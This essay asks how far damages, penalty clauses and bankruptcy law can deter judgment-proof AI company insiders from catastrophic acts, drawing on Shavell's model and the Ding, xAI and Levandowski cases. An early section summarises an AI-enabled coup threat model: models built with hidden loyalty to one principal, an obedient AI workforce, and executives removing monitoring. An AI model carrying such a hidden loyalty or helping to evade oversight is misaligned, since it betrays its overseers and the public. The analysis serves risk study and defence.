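# Judgment-proof AI insiders: how far damages, contract penalties, bonds and insurance can deter catastrophic acts

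## Insiders, catastrophic acts and civil penalties

A person is judgment-proof when a court can order them to pay more than anyone could collect from them. This is a matter of degree. Someone with $50,000 can pay in full for a $20,000 accident, but could pay at most $50,000 of a $20 million award. Civil law, under which private parties sue one another, deters harmful acts largely through the threat of having to pay for them, and this threat weakens as the harm grows beyond what the defendant can pay.

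The usual examples of judgment-proof parties are uninsured drivers and small firms that handle dangerous chemicals. People who work at frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable AI systems, are a newer example. Some of them work every day with models and code that cost billions of dollars to develop, and hardly any of them own more than a small fraction of that amount.

An insider is anyone with authorised access to a frontier company's models, code, compute (the computing power that trains and runs the models) or decisions, from an engineer to the chief executive. A catastrophic insider act is a deliberate misuse of this access that causes more harm than the wrongdoer, and perhaps the company too, could pay for. Because the threshold depends on ability to pay, the definition is broader than the word "catastrophic" suggests. It covers a coup, but also a theft by nearly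 any engineer that costs the employer a billion dollars. A private sanction is a penalty that private parties set or pursue, such as damages, a payment under a contract or a forfeited deposit. The term excludes prison and state fines.

### What insiders could do

The easiest act to picture is the theft of a model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Someone with a copy and enough chips can run the model and remove its maker's safeguards. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, concerned know-how rather than weights. According to the US Department of Justice's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips, and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, to a personal cloud account in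 2022 and 2023. By early 2023 he was also founding his own AI company in China.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, focuses on people who already run the models and so have no need to steal them. Weight theft is not among its three main risk factors. The first is singular loyalty, in which an AI workforce obeys a single leader. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse an order, and an obedient AI workforce would remove that check. The second is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its owner or the public while pursuing the interests of a hidden principal. A chief executive could have each generation of in-house systems build this loyalty into the next, until a descendant is used in a ministry or an army. The third is exclusive access, in which a handful of people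 keep unmatched capabilities in hacking, weapons design or political strategy for themselves.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all of this would need AI far more capable than any that then existed, and that building a hidden loyalty into a prominent system without being noticed would be very difficult with the methods of the time. At least one part, restricted access, has since happened. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected defenders of critical systems use Claude Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, before any wider release. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the project a useful precedent but objects that it lets a few private actors decide who may prepare for a threat of that size. The project is an example of a company coming to control who gets a dangerous capability for respectable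 safety reasons, though it is some way from one executive hoarding a model.

Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious insider threat, for reasons that affect what a lawsuit can do. An engineer who wants access beyond what his job requires has to get around controls and logs, whereas a chief executive can tell staff to lift the controls. Forethought imagines an executive demanding unmonitored access, citing productivity or even the need to reduce the company's legal liability, and thinks employees would struggle to resist.

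Employment contracts have a similar gap. xAI, which Elon Musk founded to build the Grok models, requires every employee to sign a confidentiality agreement. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against one former engineer describes the agreement as forbidding any use of confidential information unless the work requires it or an officer expressly authorises it. Those terms bind the engineer, but an officer who intends misuse might be the person whose permission makes it look proper. Company law imposes duties of loyalty on officers, and such permission would not cure a breach of them. However, someone has to bring the claim, and the wrongdoer may be the person who normally instructs the company's lawyers.

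### How a civil claim works

A contract claim requires a broken promise, and with few exceptions only the parties to the contract can bring it. The contract may fix in advance the sum owed for a breach. Common-law courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and refuse to if it works as a punishment. A tort claim requires a wrong that the law recognises whether or not anyone made a promise, such as fraud or careless injury, and whoever suffered the harm can bring it. An AI company whose engineer takes its secrets usually has both kinds of claim. Strangers harmed by a stolen or corrupted model can sue only in tort, and in a catastrophe they would suffer most of the loss.

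Torts also differ in how much fault the claimant must prove. In negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant only has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm, however careful the defendant was. Courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives.

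The distinction between negligence and strict liability hardly matters for an insider who acts on purpose, since deliberate wrongdoing is worse than carelessness and creates liability by itself. It matters a good deal for the company, which can defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it screened its staff, logged their access and did everything else a sensible firm would do, but cannot use that defence under strict liability.

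xAI's suit against Xuechen Li, one of its first twenty or so engineers, is a convenient case for following a claim through its stages. The account of events is xAI's own. Li denies wrongdoing, and LatestLY's *Elon Musk Loses Lawsuit* reported in June 2026 that the litigation against him was still going on.

A company can sue an insider only after it discovers the act. xAI says that Li copied files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI found the transfer on 11 August during a routine review of security logs, and emailed him the same day to demand that he return and delete the files. In the meetings that followed, by xAI's account, Li admitted taking the files in a handwritten statement, with his criminal lawyer present. He then signed an agreement to let forensic examiners into his accounts and devices.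 According to xAI, he did not provide the password it most needed, which he had changed on the day of the demand letter and a week later said he could not remember. xAI filed suit on 28 August, seventeen days after discovering the transfer.

The claimant alleges two breaches of contract, misappropriation of trade secrets under a federal statute, unlawful copying of computer data under a California statute, and fraud. It seeks nearly every civil remedy. Compensatory damages aim to put the claimant where it would have been without the wrong. Punitive damages are extra damages that punish malicious or fraudulent conduct and deter others from it. Some statutes allow treble damages, which are three times the proven loss. An injunction orders a defendant to do something or stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys risks a fine or jail for contempt of court.

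The injunction was the urgent part of the case for xAI, which pleaded that "monetary damages alone would be inadequate". Lawyers write this in most such cases because courts generally reserve injunctions for harm that money cannot repair. The argument has some force for trade secrets, since damages cannot erase what a rival has learned from the files. On 2 September, the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily granted most of what xAI wanted (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). It gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and passwords for examination, and barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files.

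Many suits settle before trial. If a claimant wins damages at trial, the court enters a judgment, which is a formal finding that the defendant owes a certain sum. If the defendant doesn't pay, the claimant has to find out what the defendant owns, if necessary by questioning them under oath, and then obtain further orders that let officials empty bank accounts, take part of the defendant's wages or sell property. The threat of damages therefore gives people little reason to avoid a wrong if nobody could collect the money from them.

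### Private sanctions and state punishment

Ding's case was criminal. Federal prosecutors brought it and could seek a prison sentence, but they had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant generally needs only to show that its case is more likely true than not. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft, each carrying up to ten years in prison, and seven counts of economic espionage, each carrying up to fifteen.

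The sentence was far below those figures. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. It said the judge sentenced him on 1 September to one day less than twelve months. That exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of what Ding had done. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reported that he was also fined $25,000 and ordered to pay the victim more than $189,000 in restitution. The US State Department also sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

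Damages are limited in practice to what the defendant can pay, but a prison term does not depend on the defendant's wealth. This is true even of a one-year term, which may look short next to the possible ten years for each theft count.

No company can impose any of this. It can cancel an employee's access, dismiss him, sue him, and perhaps withhold shares he has not yet earned. It can pass evidence to prosecutors, but they decide whether to charge him. It would break the law if it searched his flat or seized his phone without his consent.

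To deter insiders, a company can write private sanctions into its employment contracts without waiting for a legislature. This matters more in AI than in older industries, because criminal law may not yet cover the conduct in question. Some acts that would help a coup, such as building a secret loyalty into a model, may not be illegal, as Forethought notes, but a company can already forbid them by contract.

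A company needs the state's courts to collect a penalty unless it already holds the money, for example as a deposit, and even then the employee may sue to get it back. xAI likewise needed a court to require Li to supply his passwords. Before it sued, it could only ask for them. From 2 September he was under a judge's order to supply them, backed by the state's power to fine and jail. He could still object, because the order gave him until the next day to say which parts he would refuse under the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional protection against self-incrimination.

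Whether such a sanction can deter a catastrophic act then depends on two questions, the first of which is whether the defendant can pay. xAI says that Li sold about $7 million of its shares in the weeks before he resigned, and that the files could save a competitor billions in research costs. A competitor's savings are not the same as xAI's loss, and Li may have owned more than those shares. But if xAI lost even $1 billion, $7 million would cover only 0.7 per cent of it. Economists have built this kind of shortfall into formal models of deterrence. A claimant facing one looks for a richer defendant, and xAI also sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported the failure of that suit in June. The judge declined to treat recruiters' questions about Li's past work as an attempt to induce theft.

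Courts can usually make an engineer who lives and banks in California pay, up to the limit of what he owns. Enforcement may be impossible against a leader who has used AI to take control of the state, including its courts.

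## How limited wealth caps deterrence

The standard economic model of this shortfall dates from the 1980s. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people behave when they might cause an accident that costs more than they own. His simplest example is a person with assets of $30,000 who might incur a liability of $100,000. That person treats the accident exactly as he would treat one with a liability of $30,000, since he loses $30,000 in either case. The other $70,000 does nothing to make him careful. (It also gives him little reason to buy liability insurance, because most of the premium would go towards losses he would otherwise leave with the victim.)

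### Accidents and care

In the model, x is the person's care, meaning effort such as paying attention, measured by its cost to them in money terms. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as care increases, but by less with each extra unit. L is the loss if the accident happens, and y is the person's wealth.

Society's total cost is x + p(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected loss. The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. At that level, another dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected loss, so 1 + p′(x)L = 0, where p′(x) is the rate at which the probability changes as care increases.

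Under strict liability, an injurer who can pay the full loss L bears both the cost of care, x, and the expected loss, p(x)L, so out of self-interest he chooses x*, the level of care that minimises their sum. An injurer whose wealth y is less than L loses only y in an accident. He therefore minimises x + p(x)y and stops adding care where 1 + p′(x)y = 0. Because y is smaller than L, he takes less care than x*.

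Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer looks after a model's weights and an accidental leak would cause $10 billion of harm. If he takes x million dollars' worth of care, the chance of a leak is p(x) = 0.1e^(-x). With no care, the chance is 1 in 10, and each further million dollars' worth cuts it by about 63 per cent. If the engineer could pay the full $10 billion, he would take $6.9 million worth of care, leaving a risk of 1 in 10,000. With wealth of $100 million, he would take only $2.3 million worth, leaving a risk of 1 in 100.

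| Engineer's wealth | Care he takes | Chance of a leak | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million or less | none | 1 in 10 | $1 billion |
| $100 million | $2.3 million | 1 in 100 | $100 million |
| $1 billion | $4.6 million | 1 in 1,000 | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $6.9 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million |

Compared with the best level of care, the engineer with $100 million saves himself $4.6 million of effort and adds $99 million to the expected harm. With $10 million or less, he takes no care, because even the first dollar he spent on it would save him at most a dollar. Most people are in the top row of the table. More generally, Shavell proves in the first part of his Proposition 1 that under strict liability, people with very low assets take no care, and above some level of assets, care increases with assets.

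Limited wealth also affects whether people take up a dangerous activity. The engineer with $100 million expects the job to cost him $3.3 million, which is $2.3 million for care plus a 1 per cent chance of losing his $100 million. He will accept the job for any benefit above that, although its expected cost to society, including the harm to others, is about $102 million. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million of assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

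Negligence deters better than strict liability, which is the other half of Proposition 1. Under strict liability, more care only lowers the chance of having to pay, whereas under negligence someone who meets the court's standard of care pays nothing even if the accident happens. Reaching that standard therefore removes his whole expected liability at once. He compares the cost of meeting the standard with the cost of falling short, which is the cost of the care he would take under strict liability plus his expected payment. In the example, meeting the standard costs $6.9 million, and falling short costs more than that once his wealth passes about $3.7 billion. Above that level he takes full care, even though $3.7 billion is little more than a third of the harm. Under strict liability, someone with that wealth would leave a risk of about 1 in 3,700. Shavell proves that the switch to full care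 always comes at some level of wealth below L.

The engineer with $100 million has too little wealth for the negligence rule to make him careful. Carelessness costs him $3.3 million and proper care $6.9 million, so he is negligent. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes other weaknesses of the rule that arise even when injurers can pay. The court has to work out what proper care would have been, which could be difficult in an industry where good security practice changes every few months. Careful injurers also pay nothing for the harm they still cause, so they engage in the activity more than they should.

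The analysis so far treats care as effort, which doesn't reduce the injurer's wealth. If he has to buy care, each dollar he spends on it is a dollar that victims can no longer collect. This gives him an implicit subsidy for care, equal to the probability of an accident, and a large enough subsidy can lead him to take too much care rather than too little. T. R. Beard worked this out in 1990, and Miceli and Segerson (2002) explain it in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. For rare catastrophes, the subsidy is too small to matter much. At a risk of 1 in 100, it is one cent per dollar, which hardly changes the engineer's care.

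### Precautions that limit the size of the harm

Shavell's model assumes that injurers can make an accident less likely but cannot reduce the harm it causes. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, found that this assumption matters a good deal. If precautions reduce only the size of the harm, injurers take either the best level of care or none at all.

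This happens because the injurer can choose whether to be judgment-proof. If he keeps the possible harm within what he can pay, he bears all of it and has a full incentive to take proper care. Once he lets it exceed his wealth, he would lose everything in an accident whatever precautions he took, so he gains nothing by spending money on them.

Suppose there is a fixed 1 in 100 chance that an outsider breaks into a system. An engineer can spend $500,000 worth of effort dividing up the data, which would cut the harm from a break-in from $1 billion to $20 million. With this precaution, his expected cost is $700,000 ($500,000 plus 1 per cent of $20 million). Without it, his expected cost is 1 per cent of his wealth, because he cannot lose more than he owns. He will take the precaution only if he owns at least $70 million. (In general, the threshold is the remaining harm plus the cost of the precaution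 divided by the chance of an accident, here $20 million plus $50 million.) An engineer with $50 million could pay for the $20 million harm in full, but would still find it cheaper to skip the precaution.

Other precautions, such as driving more slowly, make an accident both less likely and less severe. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that an injurer choosing this kind of precaution takes full care above a certain level of wealth and too little below it. A shipowner, by contrast, can take separate precautions, buying navigation equipment to prevent a wreck and lifeboats to save people after one. An owner with too little wealth buys no lifeboats, since they would only reduce a bill he could never pay in full. He may still spend too much on navigation, because a wreck without lifeboats would cost him more than a wreck with them. An AI company in the same position might guard its weights heavily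 and do little to limit the damage from a leak. In each of these cases, Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that a negligence rule preserves incentives better than strict liability.

### Deliberate acts and the ceiling

An insider who steals weights on purpose faces much the same choice as someone deciding whether to take up a dangerous activity. In Shavell's model, that person goes ahead if the benefit exceeds x + p(x)y. A deliberate thief spends nothing on care, so we can drop x. He knows that he is causing harm but not whether he will have to pay for it, so we can replace p(x), the chance of harm, with q, the chance that someone identifies him, sues him and collects.

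Let G be what the act is worth to the insider, with power and other non-financial rewards converted into money, and let D be the sum that the court awards. He can lose no more than the smaller of D and y. If he cares only about the average outcome in money, nothing deters him when

G > q × min(D, y).

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, use the same condition for fines when enforcement is certain. A person offends if his gain exceeds the fine. Because the fine cannot exceed his wealth, the law deters too little whenever his wealth is less than the harm.

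If an insider has $50 million that creditors could take, and the chance of enforcement is 80 per cent, a $20 million judgment carries an expected penalty of $16 million. A $50 million judgment raises the expected penalty to $40 million, which is the most it can be, even if the court awards $1 trillion. This ceiling is the chance of enforcement (q) times the wealth creditors could take (y). If the insider expects to make $60 million from the act, a larger award will not deter him.

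The calculation assumes that the insider keeps the gain. Polinsky and Shavell assume the same for simplicity, but admit that this would often be wrong. If creditors could also take all of the gain, the insider would have a 20 per cent chance of keeping G and an 80 per cent chance of losing his $50 million, so the act would be worthwhile only if G were above $200 million. This improves deterrence when the gain is money in a bank account, but not when it is political power, or knowledge that has already made someone's new company more valuable in a country where creditors cannot collect.

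A penalty that stops rising also gives the insider no reason to stop at a bad act when he could commit a worse one. Stigler (1974) discussed this as marginal deterrence in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If a thief loses his hand for taking five dollars, he might as well take $5,000. Once the insider has caused $50 million of harm, everything he owns is already at risk, so selling the weights to a second buyer, or to a more dangerous one, adds nothing to what he could pay. The engineer who left the $1 billion risk in place responded to the same incentive.

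Stigler also noted that people who offend repeatedly are more likely to get caught. With a 1 in 10 chance of detection each time, someone who commits ten thefts has a 65 per cent chance of being detected at least once. A thief therefore has reason to prefer one large theft to many small ones, and the ceiling strengthens that incentive because the maximum penalty is no higher for the large theft. However, owners guard their most valuable property more closely and the police pursue serious crimes harder, so q may well be higher for the worst acts. But q cannot exceed 1, and even certain enforcement would raise this insider's ceiling only from $40 million to $50 million.

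### Why larger penalties do not help

The usual remedy for a low chance of enforcement is a larger award. If a wrongdoer pays in only eight cases out of ten, the court can award 1.25 times the harm, so that on average he pays for all of it. Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) gives this as the rationale for punitive damages, including triple damages.

Punitive damages work for small harms. If the insider causes $20 million of harm and the court awards $25 million, he can pay it, and his expected penalty is the full $20 million. If he causes $40 million of harm, the court awards $50 million, which is everything he has. A larger award takes no more from him, even if the court triples an award of $1 billion. The ceiling on his expected penalty, $40 million, is therefore also the largest harm that punitive damages can make his expected penalty match.

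Punitive damages are still useful against defendants who can pay, especially for smaller incidents. But they can backfire when the defendant controls the size of the harm. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest point out that they raise the cost of keeping the harm within one's means but not the cost of letting it grow beyond them. In the divided-data example, doubling the damages would raise the wealth at which the engineer takes the precaution from $70 million to $90 million.

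Becker's better-known argument is that the state can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. Police, courts and monitoring cost money, while a fine costs society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it, because someone else receives what the offender loses. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the fine deters just as many people for less money. Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning favours a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous fine.

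Once a contractual penalty equals an insider's wealth, a company cannot make up for weaker detection by raising the penalty. A company might want to try, because writing a $4 billion penalty into an employment contract costs almost nothing, whereas logging and reviewing everything that engineers do with the weights is expensive and annoys them. If the insider could pay either amount, a 1 per cent chance of paying $4 billion would be the same expected penalty as an 80 per cent chance of paying $50 million. But if he has only $50 million, a 1 per cent chance of enforcement gives an expected penalty of at most $500,000, and any further fall in that chance lowers the maximum in proportion. The company therefore has a reason to spend money on detection even if a court would enforce the clause.

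Becker wrote that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what offenders own, and that prison or other punishments then have to supplement them. He even suggested that the law should define a crime by the offender's inability to compensate for the harm, rather than by the nature of the act. A catastrophic insider act would be a crime under that definition, whatever the statutes said about AI.

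Becker measures the cost of prison to an offender as the earnings he gives up plus the monetary value he places on his freedom and the consumption he loses. A given sentence therefore costs high earners more. For a well-paid engineer with modest savings, that cost could be far more than a court could collect. Shavell also turned to imprisonment for people who would not be deterred by losing their assets, though he noted that it is costly for society. Prison's deterrent effect is also limited, because nobody can serve more than a life sentence.

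### Fear of ruin, conscience and reputation

The condition G > q × min(D, y) leaves out much of what stops people. Few people would risk everything they own for a small average gain. Most also would not rob their employer or help overthrow a government even if they were certain to get away with it. One might therefore object that the ceiling hardly matters, because the fear of losing everything, along with conscience and reputation, deters people enough without a larger judgment.

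Fear of ruin can greatly strengthen deterrence. Economists model it by assuming that each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the last. If well-being is proportional to the square root of wealth, and creditors seize the gain as well, an insider with $50 million and an 80 per cent chance of losing everything needs a prize of more than $1.2 billion to go ahead, compared with $200 million if he cares only about his average outcome. This should reassure an employer worried about theft for ordinary sums.

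But this reassurance holds only if the insider thinks he will probably be caught and expects to lose the gain if he is. At a 10 per cent chance of enforcement, a prize of about $12 million is enough to tempt him, even with the same fear of ruin. And if he gets $60 million in a form that creditors cannot reach, he has $60 million after losing the lawsuit and $110 million if he escapes it. Both are more than the $50 million he started with, so even a very cautious person would come out ahead. Fear of ruin does raise the ceiling, but neither the $1.2 billion figure nor the $40 million one depends on how much harm the act causes.

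People who commit serious offences may also be less cautious than everyone else. Becker cites estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, based on US state data for seven felonies, in which the probability of conviction usually affected the number of crimes more than the severity of the punishment did. In his model, this implies that offenders, on balance, like risk. I would not apply that result to AI engineers with much confidence, because the felonies were crimes such as robbery, burglary and car theft in the 1960s. A simpler explanation for these estimates is that people give little weight to the later years of a long sentence.

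Unlike damages, conscience can deter more strongly as the harm grows. An engineer who would copy a trade secret for $10 million might refuse any sum to help with an act that would kill thousands of people. Becker allows for this by counting "psychic" income as part of what an offence is worth and by naming greater law-abidingness among the things that would reduce crime, but he does not try to measure either.

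An insider can also lose more from a ruined reputation than a court could collect from him. A young researcher with $1 million in savings might expect to earn $30 million over his career, and would lose most of it if nobody in the industry would hire him. That prospect deters him even though none of the lost earnings would go to creditors.

For most insiders this is probably a sufficient answer, since AI companies are not full of people calculating q times y. It is much less convincing for the few who might attempt something catastrophic. Conscience encourages rather than restrains someone who believes he has a duty to release a model or give it to a particular government. How much reputation deters a person depends on whose opinion he needs. A founder, as Linwei Ding was becoming, does not need a reference from his old employer. A chief executive who expects to control a state may think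 that success would secure his reputation.

The risk also grows with the number of insiders. If only one insider in a thousand has neither the scruples nor the career prospects to hold him back, a company that gives access to 3,000 people has about a 95 per cent chance of employing at least one such person.

Damages make the most difference to people who have some scruples and face a moderate temptation. If an insider would need $30 million to overcome his conscience and can lose at most $40 million in damages, he will turn down $60 million because the two together come to $70 million, though neither alone would stop him. He will accept $80 million, and a larger judgment would not change that because he could not pay the excess.

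## What can be collected from an AI insider

The wealth y that creditors can take from an insider is usually much less than the insider owns. The judgment D can also be smaller than the sum written in a contract, because courts refuse to enforce some agreed sums.

### Penalty clauses

A company might write into every employment contract that an employee who copies a model's weights owes it $1 billion. US courts generally apply some version of section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under that section, damages fixed in advance, which lawyers call liquidated damages, must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and do not enforce it. The company can still sue for its actual loss, but it has to prove the amount.

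A $1 billion clause might be a fair estimate of damages rather than a penalty if stolen weights would cost the company about that much and nobody could prove the exact loss. The clause is much weaker if it sets the same sum for every breach, so that an engineer who emails one confidential slide to his home account owes as much as one who sells the weights. The company could fix this by setting different sums for different breaches. It would still have trouble collecting if it caught the thief before the files left the building, since under the Restatement's commentary a large fixed sum is unenforceable when the breach clearly caused no loss.

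English courts are somewhat more willing to enforce such clauses. In *Cavendish Square Holding v Makdessi* (2015), Talal El Makdessi had sold control of an advertising group for up to $147.5 million and promised not to compete with it. If he broke the promise, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and could have to sell his remaining shares cheaply. The UK Supreme Court enforced these terms. It held that a clause is a penalty only if it imposes a burden out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and that this interest may go beyond compensation.

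An AI company has an interest in preventing theft as well as in being compensated for it, so an English court might accept a larger sum than an American one. However, the judges in Makdessi's case gave weight to his having negotiated with expert legal advice, which an engineer who signs his employer's standard contract has not done.

The American rule also makes it hard to increase the sum to make up for thieves who escape, because the increase is not part of anyone's loss in the case before the court. Harm to strangers is also difficult to include, because the company could hardly count it in an estimate of its own loss unless it expected to have to pay for it.

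The penalty rule makes little difference for an engineer with a few million dollars, because he could not pay even the sum a court would enforce. It matters more for founders and the richest executives, who could pay a good part of a very large sum.

### Exempt assets, trusts and transfers

Gilles (2006), in *The Judgment-Proof Society*, argues that the law, rather than poverty, makes most Americans judgment-proof. Creditors usually cannot take more than 25 per cent of a debtor's wages. State laws protect the value of a home up to a limit, and most states protect all savings in tax-qualified retirement accounts. Property in a trust is sometimes protected too. With rare exceptions, these protections apply even if the debtor caused the harm on purpose.

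Exemptions protect a smaller share of a rich insider's wealth than of a teacher's, because a teacher's main assets may be a house and a pension. But some exemptions have no dollar limit. Florida and Texas limit the acreage of a protected home but not its value, and protected retirement accounts can grow very large if they hold shares in a successful start-up.

Creditors collect little from individuals' own assets, though insurance usually hides this. Gilles cites an industry estimate that personal liability claims cost $84 billion in the United States in 2003, of which only 2 per cent came from the personal assets of underinsured defendants. Liability policies almost always exclude deliberate wrongs, so victims of a catastrophic insider act would have to rely on the insider's personal assets for any money they recovered from him.

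According to Gilles, tort defendants also have time to rearrange what they own, typically several years between the start of the suit and the judgment. He quotes the bankruptcy scholar Lynn LoPucki, who thought in 1996 that most individuals and businesses were probably either judgment-proof already or able to become so in that time. An insider who plans a theft can start even earlier because, unlike a careless driver, he chooses the date and can move his assets before anyone has a reason to watch them.

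Freezing the defendant's assets at the start would help, and English courts can do this where there is a real risk that the defendant will hide them. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally cannot freeze assets just to protect an ordinary claim for damages. Attachment under state law, which ties up property before judgment, is often available to contract claimants but hardly ever to tort claimants, partly because nobody yet knows how much a tort claim is worth. A valid liquidated damages clause sets a definite amount, so it might let a company tie up an engineer's money before he moves it. That could be worth more to the company than a larger sum it never collects.

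Creditors can ask a court to undo some transfers, such as gifts the debtor made to keep property from them. US bankruptcy law generally covers transfers made in the previous two years, and California law covers the previous four. Several states, including Nevada and South Dakota, let people shield assets from creditors in a trust while remaining its beneficiary. A bankruptcy court can undo transfers made to these trusts in the previous ten years, but only if someone proves that the debtor meant to defraud or obstruct creditors. Creditors have to find each transfer and may have to litigate over it, and a debtor can use that expense to bargain for a lower payment.

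### Shares in a private company

Many AI insiders hold much of their wealth as shares or options in their employer. Creditors generally cannot take unvested shares, which the employee has not yet earned, and the employer can usually cancel them when the employee leaves. Vested shares belong to the employee, but a private company normally restricts who can buy them and may have a right to match any offer, so a creditor who seizes them might have to wait for a buyer or accept a discount.

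The insider's act may also destroy the value of his shares. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in cash and $20 million in vested shares. If he leaks the weights and the shares fall by 90 per cent, he has $4 million left instead of $22 million. The model in the previous section treats y as fixed, but this engineer's y falls as the harm to his employer rises. Selling the shares beforehand would protect him from that loss. It would also leave him with cash, which creditors can seize more easily than private shares if they find it in time, but which he can move or spend much more easily.

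### Bankruptcy and debts that survive it

Filing for bankruptcy immediately stops nearly all civil proceedings against a debtor, including attempts to collect a judgment. At the end of the case, the court normally discharges his unpaid debts, so creditors can no longer claim them from his later earnings.

Deliberate wrongdoers get less relief from bankruptcy. Under section 523(a)(6) of the US Bankruptcy Code, an individual's debts for "willful and malicious injury" to other people or their property survive the discharge. The Supreme Court read this exception narrowly in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998), holding that the debtor must have intended the injury itself, not just the act that led to it.

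Bankruptcy law's distinction between intentional and reckless injury might help the employer more than the victims of a catastrophe. An engineer who sells a model's weights to a rival knows he is injuring his employer, so the employer's claim should survive his bankruptcy. If the buyer later uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, the engineer may have been reckless about the patients without intending to hurt them, and he could argue that bankruptcy wipes out what he owes them.

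A surviving debt raises y because creditors can pursue future income, but the increase is small compared with a catastrophic loss. Suppose the engineer takes home $400,000 a year and creditors can take a quarter of it, the usual federal maximum. They would receive $100,000 a year, which over thirty years is worth about $1.5 million today at 5 per cent interest. At the same rate, interest on a $1 billion judgment would be $50 million a year. The engineer may also struggle to find another job at that salary, or may move to a country where creditors have to restart their efforts to collect.

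Gilles points out that American law treats people who default on student loans much more harshly. The Education Department can take money from their pay, tax refunds and Social Security without a court order, and annual collections more than doubled between 1998 and 2004, to over $5.7 billion. Similar powers over deliberate wrongdoers would help many ordinary victims, but would add little to what victims could collect from an engineer who owed $1 billion.

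### When a new employer pays

An insider who leaves for a competitor may ask it for an indemnity, a promise to cover any claim his old employer brings. If the new employer keeps the promise and can afford the whole judgment, the insider loses nothing however large D is, and y no longer limits what the victim receives.

Indemnification therefore improves compensation but removes the financial threat to the engineer, who decides whether to take the files. It gives the new employer a reason to check what its recruits bring. But if the new employer expects to gain more from hiring the engineer than it will pay his old employer, it may treat the indemnity as part of the cost of recruiting him.

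California law puts some limits on a new employer's promise to indemnify an engineer. A promise to indemnify someone for a future act is void if he knows the act is unlawful when he does it. A promise that covers a wrong already committed is valid unless the wrong was a felony. Stealing trade secrets can be a felony, so the engineer cannot be sure that the promise is enforceable. He may still expect his new employer to pay to settle the dispute.

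### Levandowski and Google

Anthony Levandowski was a leading engineer on Google's self-driving car project, later called Waymo. According to FreightWaves' *Uber, judge skeptical of Levandowski’s tactics to protect wealth from creditors*, Google paid him $50.6 million in December 2015 and another $75.9 million in July 2016. He left in January 2016, between the two payments, and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber bought for nearly $700 million. Prosecutors alleged that he had copied 14,000 project documents to his own laptop before he left.

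Keller Benvenutti Kim's *Motion Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105(a) and 363(b)* (2022), which Levandowski's bankruptcy lawyers filed to get the final settlement approved, gives the dates. The parties to the Otto deal signed an indemnification agreement on 11 April 2016, the same day as the merger agreements. A company called Apparate promised to cover certain claims against Levandowski, subject to conditions, and Uber gave a limited guarantee of that promise. Google began arbitration, a private alternative to a court case, in October. Seven weeks later Levandowski set up a charitable trust, and he soon put $7 million into it.

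In December 2019 the arbitrators ruled against him and his co-founder, Lior Ron. According to Business Insider, the arbitrators found that the two had competed unfairly and breached their obligations by starting a rival company and bringing over Google employees. Google won back a $120 million bonus, plus interest and legal fees. The main part of the award was therefore money Google had paid him, rather than an estimate of what the documents were worth.

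A San Francisco court confirmed the award on 4 March 2020 and entered judgment for $179,047,998.64. Levandowski filed for bankruptcy the same day, listing $50 million to $100 million in assets and $100 million to $500 million in liabilities. Those assets would have covered 28 to 56 per cent of the judgment, before any exemptions or legal costs.

Uber had already paid Ron's whole $9.7 million settlement with Google, but it denied owing Levandowski anything. Levandowski sued Uber in July 2020, and Uber responded with several counterclaims, including one for fraud. FreightWaves reported Uber's claim that he had sheltered more than $66 million in entities belonging to relatives and friends. FreightWaves also reported that he had transferred over $9.2 million to his new company, his fiancée, his family and his lawyers in the 90 days before the filing.

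Uber wanted to avoid a large bill, so its account of his finances was not neutral. But the bankruptcy judge, Hannah Blumenstiel, was suspicious too. She told the parties that she viewed many of the transactions immediately before the filing "with an incredibly jaundiced eye".

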